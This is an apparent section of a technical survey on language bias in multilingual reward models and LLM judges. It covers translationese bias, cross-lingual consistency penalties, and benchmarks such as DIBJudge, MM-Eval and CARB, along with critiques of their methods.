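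To see the effect, suppose an English original scores $f$, an equally good reply written in Hindi scores $f + b$, and one translated into Hindi scores $f + b + c$. Here $b$ is the language offset and $c$ is a bonus for translationese. The gap on every parallel pair is $b + c$, so the penalty is zero whenever

$$b + c = 0.$$

If $b = 1.0$ and $c = 0.4$ before training, the model can reduce the score gap on the parallel data to zero by changing $b$ to −0.4 and leaving $c$ alone. It then scores native Hindi 0.4 points below equally good English. Subtracting the average gap measured on translations from the Hindi scores produces the same error without any training.

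### A test for translationese bias

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published DIBJudge (Disentangled Information Bottleneck Judge), which they describe as the first method designed to reduce translationese bias. They define this bias as a judge's preference for machine-translated text over human-written text, even when the translation is flawed.

Their main test uses Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They chose ten languages from each of three groups, with high, medium and low resources, and took 200 items per language. For each human text, they made a competitor by translating it into another language and back with the open translation model NLLB-200. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. A judge then chose between them twice, once in each order. Bias severity is

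$$S = \frac{\text{items where the judge picks the machine version both times}}{\text{items where the judge picks the same version both times}}.$$

With GPT-4o as the judge, severity was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

The meaning of $S$ depends on the texts. In one setting, both versions are correct. If they are also equally well written, an unbiased judge should score about 0.5, while a judge that always prefers the human text would score 0. In the other setting, Zhang and colleagues added an error to the machine version, so the ideal score is 0, but $S$ also rises when a judge misses the error. If a judge with no preference for either style missed the error 60% of the time, independently in each order, and guessed in those cases, it would pick the machine version 30% of the time in each order and score about 0.16.

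Poor comprehension might therefore explain much of the link with language resources. A judge that can't read Yoruba has to guess, which gives 0.5. The detailed results all come from the setting with errors, and the base model's highest value there was 0.47, in Yoruba. A better test would put the same error in the human version half the time. An unbiased judge would then pick the machine version half the time overall, however many errors it missed, and a higher share would mean a real preference for machine text.

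Besides Belebele, Zhang and colleagues used answers from Aya, a collection of open-ended instructions, and news summaries from XL-Sum. In the published Chinese examples from both, the version with an added error repeats the human text almost word for word and shows no sign of back-translation. If those examples are typical, the tests on Aya and XL-Sum measured error detection more than translationese bias.

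### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges mistake two other properties for quality. One is closeness to English in the model's hidden states, and the other is how easily the model can predict the text from its English translation. They measured them as

$$\text{LAS}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\big(h_l(x), \mu_{\text{en},l}\big), \qquad \text{CSS}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(x_j \mid x_{\text{en}}, x_{<j}).$$

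The first, the language alignment score, is the cosine similarity between the text's state $h_l$ and the average English state $\mu_{\text{en},l}$, averaged over the model's $L$ layers. The second, cross-lingual sequence surprisal, is lower when the text's $T$ tokens are easier to predict from the English version $x_{\text{en}}$.

Judges chose the machine version more often when it was closer to English than the human version was. The machine versions that won also tended to be more predictable. Both findings are correlations, and the first is in doubt because Zhang and colleagues report the opposite sign for the same measure of relative closeness in an appendix. The appendix also describes the measure differently, as structural divergence between a translation and its source, so the two passages may not refer to the same quantity.

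Some indirect evidence supports predictability. The judges in these tests compare two texts in the same language, and Zhou and colleagues found that within a language, less predictable chat responses mostly got lower scores, the reverse of the pattern between languages. This evidence is modest because their measure also depends on length.

### How DIBJudge trains two branches

DIBJudge uses a small encoder to turn the input into two representations, $z_r$ for the judge and $z_b$ for the suspected sources of bias. The judge bases its verdict on $z_r$ and never receives $z_b$, which exists only during training. The loss has four terms:

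$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{compress}} + \gamma L_{\text{bias}} + \lambda L_{\text{separate}}.$$

The task term trains the judge to reach the right verdict. The compression term limits how much information about the input $z_r$ can carry, by keeping its distribution close to standard Gaussian noise. The bias term trains $z_b$ on two tasks, a contrastive task with back-translated text and a task of predicting which band of log-probability the text falls into. The last term is

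$$L_{\text{separate}} = \sum_{i,j} \widehat{\text{Cov}}(z_{r,i}, z_{b,j})^2,$$

the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of one branch and every feature of the other. The idea is to gather closeness to English and predictability in $z_b$, then push anything correlated with them out of $z_r$.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge on the same data as the mR3 judges. It reached 91.4% accuracy on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for mR3, and 91.0% on the English RewardBench, compared with 90.1%. These are good results, but they do not test for translationese bias. Both responses in an M-RewardBench comparison are machine translations, so a bonus for translated text raises both scores and cancels out, as a language offset does.

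They report that bias severity fell by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their detailed results for the setting with errors give a less uniform picture:

| Bias severity, ordinary fine-tuning → DIBJudge | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.074 → 0.012 (−84%) | 0.085 → 0.013 (−85%) | 0.117 → 0.097 (−17%) |
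| Aya | 0.103 → 0.043 (−58%) | 0.138 → 0.055 (−60%) | 0.266 → 0.164 (−38%) |
| XL-Sum | 0.086 → 0.022 (−74%) | 0.123 → 0.012 (−90%) | 0.168 → 0.069 (−59%) |

The average reductions in this table are 62%, 52% and 75%. The 80% for Belebele may come from the setting without errors. Zhang and colleagues say that low-resource languages improved most, but in this table those languages had the smallest percentage reduction on all three datasets.

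It is also unclear whether the method's success depends on the two suspected causes. In one comparison, DIBJudge without the bias term had a severity of 0.039, almost as low as the full method's 0.031. In another, which may use different test data, severity was 0.421 without the two bias tasks and 0.147 with both. Training also reduced the correlation between a response's length and its grade from 0.55 to 0.31, although neither bias task concerns length, so DIBJudge may work partly by discouraging shortcuts in general.

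To check the separation, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell human text from machine text. It was right 96.1% of the time using $z_b$ and 50.3% using $z_r$, which is no better than guessing. With the states of an ordinary fine-tuned judge, it was right 82.4% of the time. However, the separation term removes the linear correlations that such a classifier uses. A nonlinear classifier might still find traces of translation in $z_r$.

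### Belebele's human texts are translations

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses passages from FLORES-200, whose creators took English passages from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage and had native speakers translate them. Annotators wrote Belebele's questions and answers in English. The people who translated these had to match the wording of the translated passages, which Bandarkar and colleagues concede could increase translationese.

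Outside English, the "human-authored" texts in DIBJudge's Belebele test are human translations from English. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they call the references human-authored "or high-quality translated". The test compares a human translation with a machine's round-trip version of it, so it can show whether a judge prefers the machine's style to a human translator's, but not how the judge would treat text first written in Hindi, for example. XL-Sum's summaries come from BBC news in many languages and are probably closer to native writing, but it is one of the two datasets whose published examples with errors show no back-translation.

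### Could alignment with English make the bias worse?

Contrastive training on parallel responses moves a model's hidden states for responses in other languages closer to those for the English versions. If Zhang and colleagues are right that closeness to English misleads judges, this training could increase a reward model's preference for translationese.

The two aims don't have to conflict. A contrastive objective only requires a Hindi reply to be more similar to its own English version than to other replies, and training can achieve this without moving all Hindi text closer to the average English state. The suspected bias also depends on a difference between texts in the same language, so if training moves native and translated Hindi equally far toward English, neither gains an advantage. The risk comes from training only on translated Hindi, which could move its states closer to English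 while leaving those of native Hindi farther away.

Training three copies of one reward model on the same preference data could settle this. The first would have no alignment term. The second would have a contrastive term on English responses translated into Hindi, and the third would have the same term, but with half of the pairs made by translating Hindi originals into English. All three would then score native and machine-translated Hindi replies that Hindi speakers had rated equally good without knowing which were translated. If the second model gave translated replies a larger scoring advantage than the first did, alignment would have worsened the bias. If the third did not, the cause would be the choice of parallel data rather than alignment itself.

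The researchers should also measure how far each kind of Hindi text moved toward English. If the second model became more biased without a larger difference in closeness, something other than closeness would have to explain the added bias. No one seems to have run such an experiment. DIBJudge's results cannot stand in for one, because its contrastive task trains the branch that the judge does not use.

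### Editing, weighting and reversing the translations

The most direct remedy is to have people correct the translations. Pokharel and colleagues used such post-edited texts as preference data, with the edited version as the winner and the raw machine translation as the loser. They took 100 pairs for each of eight languages, all translated from English, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, CAPO (Confidence-Aware Preference Optimization), minimizes

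$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The trained model assigned a higher probability to the edited version more often than models trained with DPO did. Pokharel and colleagues reported an average improvement of 16%, with English as the only exception. On open-ended questions in seven languages, a GPT-4 judge gave CAPO's model an average score of 7.40 out of 10, versus 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the starting model.

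The experiment supports using post-edits as training data more than it supports the extra term with $\alpha$. This term uses the winner's log-probability divided by the loser's. Pokharel and colleagues say that this ratio grows as the model more clearly prefers the winner, but it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. The ratio is 0.8 if the winner has −40 and the loser −50, and 1.25 if the values are swapped. The term therefore works against the preference it is meant to strengthen. CAPO's better accuracy may instead be due to measuring accuracy by comparing the two texts' raw probabilities, which CAPO trains directly, while DPO trains them relative to a reference model.

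A developer could apply the consistency penalty to an English response and its edited translation, and use the preference loss to teach the model to prefer the edited translation to the raw one. The model would then learn to match scores across languages and still mark down damaged text. This combination is untested. Without instructions to leave factual errors in weak responses alone, editors would repair more of them. Post-editing may also leave much translationese, since editors start from a machine translation.

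Another option is to give doubtful translations less weight:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i^a - r_i^b\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is an estimate of translation quality between 0 and 1. CAPO does not do this, because its extra term depends on the model's own probabilities. There appears to be no test of quality weights in a consistency penalty for reward models. MrGuard used a simple version for its training data, discarding translations whose safety label had changed.

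Quality weights should help with damage. They could also catch repaired errors if the quality estimate compares the meaning of both texts, but an accurate translation keeps its full weight even if it sounds foreign. In one DIBJudge experiment, Zhang and colleagues used seven translation systems to make the back-translations for the contrastive task. Better systems did not produce less biased judges, and the severity of the bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. This is only weak evidence that overall translation quality is a poor guide to the bias, because they used these texts as examples of translationese rather than as equals of the originals. The weighting penalty also has little force in languages such as Zulu if most translations there are poor.

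Starting from originals in other languages deals with translationese more directly. When a developer translates a Hindi original into English, the English version gets the bonus. If the bonus $c$ is the same in both languages, the score gap is now $b - c$ instead of $b + c$. With equal numbers of pairs in each direction, the average penalty is

$$\frac{(b+c)^2 + (b-c)^2}{2} = b^2 + c^2,$$

which is zero only if both the offset and the bonus are zero. Even a small share of Hindi originals rules out the false solution $b = -c$, although training then has less pressure to correct it. If the bonus differs between languages, some bias can remain. In particular, the penalty is still zero if the model favors translations in one language and marks them down by the same amount in the other.

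Suitable originals exist, such as the non-English comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. No one seems to have compared the two translation directions for consistency training. The nearest evidence is from Pombal and colleagues, whose judge did slightly better on MM-Eval with examples written directly in each language than with translated ones.

Developers can also train models to write more naturally. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) describes a DPO method that uses artificially altered texts as preference data. The method made models' vocabulary and grammar more natural in experiments covering English, French and Chinese. Similar pairs might teach a reward model to score native writing above translationese, though the paper does not test reward models.

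### Testing on text written in the language

A benchmark made by translation cannot show how an evaluator treats native text. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, argue that translating whole preference datasets adds errors and unnatural wording that can make the original labels wrong. They built their benchmark with less translation, but it still includes a good deal:

| Part of MM-Eval | Items | Origin of the text |
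|---|---|---|
| Chat | 444 | Conversations that people wrote and ranked |
| Linguistics | 450 | Word lists from annotators, for tasks such as finding rhymes |
| Reasoning | 1,970 | A language model's solutions in the language of the question |
| Language mixing | 1,203 | Translated prompts and GPT-4o responses, revised by native speakers |
| Safety | 914 | Translated prompts and unsafe responses, with new safe responses from GPT-4o-mini |

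The safety part has its own flaw for measuring translationese. In each item, only the unsafe response is a machine translation, so a judge that dislikes translationese gets the item right more easily. Son and colleagues note that the safe responses are more fluent, but consider the labels valid because those responses are better in both safety and fluency.

MM-Eval may still predict how useful a reward model is in practice better than translated benchmarks. Son and colleagues had five reward models choose the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' results closely tracked their MM-Eval scores ($R^2 = 0.85$) but had almost no relation to their M-RewardBench scores. With only five models and one kind of task, this is weak evidence about translationese in particular.

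A further part of MM-Eval tests consistency in 122 languages. It uses Belebele's human translations, with a proper reading test as the good response and a scrambled one as the bad response. For each language $i$, Son and colleagues computed the average margin $\Delta S_i$ and compared it with the largest:

$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}.$$

A score of 1 means the margin is the same in every language. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. In languages with fewer resources, good responses got lower scores and bad ones got higher scores. Skywork-LLaMA, one of the reward models with this pattern, is also in the audit by Zhou and colleagues. This supports the suspicion that some of the generous scores in that audit came from missed faults. The index uses only margins, so it ignores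 any offset between languages.

Chat is the most useful part of MM-Eval for judging performance on native text. DIBJudge led mR3 by 2.2 points on MM-Eval as a whole (87.5% to 85.3%) but by only 0.5 points on Chat (92.8% to 92.3%), or about two of the 444 items. The difference on Chat is too small to show that removing translationese bias helped with text that people wrote in their own languages.

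## When answers should score differently

Even a faultless translation can deserve a different score from its original, because a response may have merits or faults in one language that it lacks in another. A consistency penalty shrinks score differences caused by this language-specific quality by the same fraction as it shrinks those caused by bias.

### Faults that exist in only one language

Suppose a hotel uses a language model to answer guests, and the English reply is "Please wait a moment." In Korean, "잠시만 기다려 주세요" suits a guest, while "잠깐 기다려" is for a close friend or a child. Japanese has the same contrast between "少々お待ちください" and "ちょっと待って". English grammar does not mark this difference. A reward model should score the casual Korean reply lower than the English one, because Korean guests would notice that it is too familiar.

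Literal translation also ruins wordplay. "The baker quit because he couldn't make enough dough" is a joke because "dough" also means money. The Hindi word आटा doesn't mean money, so the literal translation fails as an answer to a Hindi speaker who asked for a joke. A poem translated word for word also loses its rhyme and meter.

Advice can be right in one country and wrong in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the emergency number, which is 911 in the United States but 112 in India. Likewise, an employer in most US states can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, while German law often requires one.

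A user's language is only a rough guide to their country. In an emergency, a Spanish speaker in Texas needs to call 911, and an English speaker in Delhi needs to call 112. An evaluator that has no other information about a user can reasonably take the language as a clue, but anything the user says about where they live should override it.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal bias

The real quality of response $i$ in language $\ell$ has two parts: $f_i$, which depends only on the content, and $g_{i,\ell}$, the language-specific quality. With $d_{i,\ell}$ again as the evaluator's bias, the score is

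$$r_{i,\ell} = f_i + g_{i,\ell} + d_{i,\ell}.$$

Ideally, training would remove the differences in $d$ and keep the differences in $g$. But for any number $h_{i,\ell}$,

$$r_{i,\ell} = f_i + (g_{i,\ell} + h_{i,\ell}) + (d_{i,\ell} - h_{i,\ell}),$$

so the same scores fit any split between the two terms. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Suppose the English hotel reply scores 2.0 and the casual Korean one 0.5. The evaluator is unbiased if the rudeness deserves a 1.5-point deduction, biased against Korean if it deserves none, and too lenient if it deserves 3 points. The scores alone don't show which is the case. Equal scores wouldn't show that the evaluator is scoring correctly either, because an evaluator that can't recognize rudeness in Korean would give both replies 2.0. Scoring more parallel responses doesn't help, because each new pair adds another unknown $g$ and $d$.

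Zhou and colleagues leave $g$ out of their formula, so a real difference in quality counts toward the language's baseline if it affects all responses, or toward the leftovers if it affects only some. The 18.8% of variance that they attribute to particular combinations of response and language may therefore include differences that an evaluator should keep.

Human ratings can separate $g$ from $d$ only if the raters share a scale. Zhou and colleagues note that 3.5 stars on Tabelog, a Japanese restaurant site, often mark an excellent restaurant, whereas 4.5 stars on Google Maps are ordinary in the United States. Korean and American raters could differ in the same way. Bilingual raters avoid much of this problem. People who read only Korean can still compare two Korean replies, and those comparisons can check the evaluator's margins but not its language offset.

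### CARB, a benchmark of cultural fit

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, which tests whether evaluators can detect answers from the wrong culture. It has 8,576 items in ten languages, covering everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and idioms. The material comes from guides to different cultures, the World Values Survey, collections of toxic text, and lists of idioms. GPT-4o turned some of it into questions and translated the English prompts, and three annotators corrected the results.

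In each item, the evaluator must pick the one good response out of four. Strong language models wrote the good responses using notes on the right culture. For the bad ones, the researchers gave models notes that did not match the culture. A bad response can therefore be fluent and plausible but describe the customs of another place.

| Share of items right | Type | Average of ten languages | German | Arabic | English |
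|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Judge | 76.5% | 83.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 75.9% | 85.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 73.0% | 78.1% | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 71.0% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 77.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Both reward models scored higher than the leading judge in English but lower in all nine other languages. Evaluators did well on safety and worst on values, where the researchers describe the right answer as subjective.

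CARB scores also predicted which reward models were useful for cultural tasks. The researchers had 20 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from each of four language models on three cultural tests. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its results on these tests averaged 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for the translated M-RewardBench. CARB has an advantage because it covers the same subject matter as the tests. Still, a reward model can evidently rank translated responses well but judge poorly what suits a particular place.

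### Is a lower score for the wrong language an error?

The consistency test in the CARB study translates the response but not the prompt. It uses 100 cultural knowledge questions per language and compares ten language versions of each response with the version in the prompt's language.

Consistency varied widely, and reward models that did better on CARB were generally more consistent. The best of the five tested, built on a Qwen model, was most consistent with Chinese prompts. Two others, built on Llama and Gemma, were biased toward English. The researchers suspect that these differences reflect the main language of each model's pretraining data. A reward model with a narrow range of scores would also look more consistent unless they rescaled the scores first.

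A lower score may be correct when the reply is in a different language from the prompt. In one example from a related test, the prompt asks in Chinese which beliefs about Chinese people are true, and the reply is in Spanish, which most people who ask in Chinese could not read. The study acknowledges that a mismatch lowers scores because reward models learn from prompts and responses in the same language. It argues that a robust reward model should minimize this effect, since someone who doesn't know English well may want a reply in another language.

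A user who wants a reply in a different language from their question would normally ask for it, and an evaluator can reward a reply for following that request. Without a request, a Spanish reply to a Chinese question is worse than a Chinese one. Penalizing a reward model for scoring the two replies differently would teach it to ignore the reply's language. A language model trained against that reward model would then get no less reward for answering in a language the user can't read.

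A better test would score the Spanish translation of a reply with three prompts: the original Chinese prompt translated into Spanish, the Chinese prompt with a request to answer in Spanish, and the Chinese prompt alone. The first two scores should match, and the third should be lower. If the first two differ, the evaluator is biased or the translation has changed the quality.

How much to penalize an answer for not being in the question's language is a separate question. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges chose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in the other language, some judges, such as Aya-Expanse-32B, almost always preferred the English answer, while others almost always preferred the answer in the question's language. The preference for English is hard to defend. Preferring the question's language is sensible, but a judge that always does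 so will choose a wrong answer over a correct one in English.

### The case for consensus on cultural questions

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, argue that even cultural questions should get consistent answers across languages when the model has been told who the user is. In their example, a user with a British persona asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Resck et al. consider this a failure to follow instructions because the user has not changed.

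C-3PO trains language models rather than evaluators. The model answers each multiple-choice question in eight languages, and its most common answer becomes the preferred answer of a DPO pair in every language. In languages where the model gave a different answer, that answer becomes the rejected one. The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday life in different countries, with the country names removed.

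The table shows results before and after training. Agreement is a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every invalid answer as a disagreement.

| Model | Agreement, with a persona | Answers that fit the persona | Cultural knowledge, eight training countries | Cultural knowledge, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.324 → 0.409 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% | 59.5% → 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.424 → 0.473 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 62.2% → 56.7% |
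| Gemma-2-27B | 0.618 → 0.664 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% | 65.7% → 63.3% |

All three models became more consistent, but only the smallest kept its ability to answer as the persona would. Llama's answers agreed with each other more often, but fewer of them suited the user, which is the opposite of what should happen if the argument about personas is right.

The training data may be part of the cause. The training questions seem to have had no persona, so the model learned to give the same answer everywhere to questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Resck and colleagues say that adapting to the prompt's language is often appropriate when there is no persona, and they recommend consistency training only when an explicit persona defines the culture. Training with a persona in every prompt, and with winning answers that fit that persona, would test their argument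 more directly.

A softer version recovered most of Llama's losses. It adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each option across languages, gives more weight to languages in which the model is more confident, and skips questions where the top two options are within 0.15 of each other. Answers fit the persona 48.2% of the time, and accuracy on cultural knowledge rose to 67.9% for the training countries and 60.3% for the others. Agreement did not change significantly. The three changes were not tested separately for this effect, so it is unclear which helped.

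### The case against strict agreement

In their paper on direct consistency optimization, Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures. Their experiments could not detect such a loss because they used translated questions with the same correct answer in every language.

Han and colleagues applied four ways of aligning languages to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and tested it in six languages. All four raised average accuracy on general academic questions, where the answer doesn't depend on culture, and lowered it on BLEnD, which tests cultural knowledge. A contrastive objective on the model's middle layer gave the largest gain on academic questions, 2.3 points. A variant of DPO gained 1.9 points there but lost 3.4 on BLEnD. As training went on, the models also became more likely to choose answers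 associated with the United States or Britain when the question wasn't in English.

These results conflict less with those of Resck and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies defined success in opposite ways. Both removed the country names from BLEnD questions. If a model names one snack in Korean and another in Greek, Han and colleagues count both answers as correct when each fits the country they associate with the language, while Resck and colleagues count the pair as a disagreement. The first standard makes more sense when there is no persona, and the second when there is one, provided that the shared answer suits the user.

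The studies also differ in which country they use to represent a language. For Spanish, Han and colleagues chose Spain, while Resck and colleagues chose Mexico. Developers training a reward model to favor local answers would have to make the same choice, and the model could then mark down answers that are good for speakers in other countries.

### Penalizing only some items

The simplest safeguard is to apply the penalty only where the right answer is the same everywhere, as in arithmetic or chemistry:

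$$L = \sum_i m_i\,\big(r_i^a - r_i^b\big)^2,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for such items and 0 for the rest. According to Resck and colleagues, CALM, which trains on majority votes across languages, covers only questions that do not depend on culture.

Choosing the items carefully may not be enough, because training on some items changes the weights the model uses for all of them. Han and colleagues trained on translated general instructions, and on ordinary parallel sentences for the contrastive objective, but accuracy on cultural questions fell. Wording can also matter when the right answer is the same in every language. For example, a correct solution to an equation is still rude if it addresses a Korean teacher in casual speech.

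One way to look for such damage is to have native speakers write pairs of replies with the same content, only one of which suits the reader. The pairs should cover topics left out of the penalty. If a reward model trained with the penalty picks the suitable reply less often than a copy trained without it, the damage has spread to those topics.

### Matching margins

A margin penalty preserves a real difference between languages if both replies share it, but not if it affects only one reply. In the hotel example, the polite and casual Korean replies have the same English translation, so the English margin is zero and the penalty pulls the Korean margin toward zero.

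If Korean labels put the two replies 1.5 points apart and the model fits them with squared error, the remaining margin is

$$\frac{1.5}{1 + 2\lambda},$$

or 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$. A penalty that matches both Korean scores to the English one would leave $1.5/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.75. In this case, matching margins does more damage than matching scores at the same $\lambda$.

Such pairs can arise when a developer starts from Korean originals, but not when the developer translates each English reply once. Starting from Korean originals is otherwise a good way to avoid favoring translationese. A developer could drop pairs whose English versions are identical or nearly so.

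The main evidence on margin matching comes from Zhao and colleagues' work on safety, which did not test cultural fit. A test for damage to cultural fit would measure the score margin between polite and casual Korean replies before and after training, dividing each margin by the spread of Korean scores.

### Allowing a tolerance band

A tolerance band leaves small gaps alone:

$$L = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; |r_i^a - r_i^b| - \varepsilon\big)^2.$$

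With $\varepsilon = 1$, the penalty is zero for a gap of 0.8 and 0.25 for a gap of 1.5. If labels in both languages support a gap of 1.5, training with $\lambda = 1$ reduces it to 1.17, compared with 0.5 without the band. But the band equally preserves a bias of the same size and any language offset smaller than $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the average gap first would remove the offset, but also any real difference that affects the whole language.

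Liu, Qi and colleagues include this kind of tolerance in their definition of consistency, but they train for full agreement. The softer version of C-3PO is related because it skips doubtful questions, but it allows no gaps on the questions it keeps. Nobody appears to have tested a tolerance band on a reward model.

Bilingual raters could help set $\varepsilon$ by scoring a sample of responses and their translations. The developer would then choose an $\varepsilon$ large enough to cover most of the real differences the raters found. The developer would also monitor items with real differences larger than $\varepsilon$, such as a wrong emergency number. If the model's score gaps on these items shrink after training while the raters' gaps do not, $\varepsilon$ is too small.

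### A separate term for each language

The most ambitious option is to have the model compute a score in two parts,

$$r_\ell(x,y) = f(x,y) + g_\ell(x,y),$$

and apply the consistency penalty only to $f$. On its own this solves nothing, because the model can make $f$ constant and put the whole score, including its bias, into $g_\ell$. A penalty on the size of $g_\ell$ would discourage this, but it would also shrink real differences. The model needs labels from native speakers to learn what belongs in $g_\ell$.

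Some evidence suggests that a model can handle academic and cultural questions separately. Han and colleagues added vectors to the hidden states of their 48-layer model. A vector pointing toward English helped most with academic questions at layer 20, while one pointing toward local answers helped most with cultural questions at layer 28. Using the two vectors together improved accuracy on both kinds of question. However, the vectors had less effect on the most strongly aligned models, and some of the loss in cultural accuracy remained.

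The closest work on evaluators is Think-as-Locals, from the CARB study, which trains judges to write down criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. The score of a 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on three of CARB's languages. Another reasoning method trained on comparable data reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the data, nearly half of which the researchers curated alongside the benchmark. The judges were trained without a consistency penalty, but the result suggests that evaluators can learn to judge local quality from suitable examples.

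Like per-language thresholds, a separate term requires the system to recognize the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi safety prompts inside English text, and a standard detector labeled 44% of them as English. Applying the English threshold raised the share of responses that passed from 50% to 75%.

Native speakers could test $f$ and $g_\ell$ by changing one thing at a time. Correcting only the politeness of a Korean reply should raise $g_\ell$ and leave $f$ unchanged. Adding a factual error that matters equally everywhere should lower $f$ and leave $g_\ell$ unchanged. Bilingual raters should also pick out parallel responses that they consider equally good in both languages. If $g_\ell$ still differs between those versions, it is absorbing language bias.
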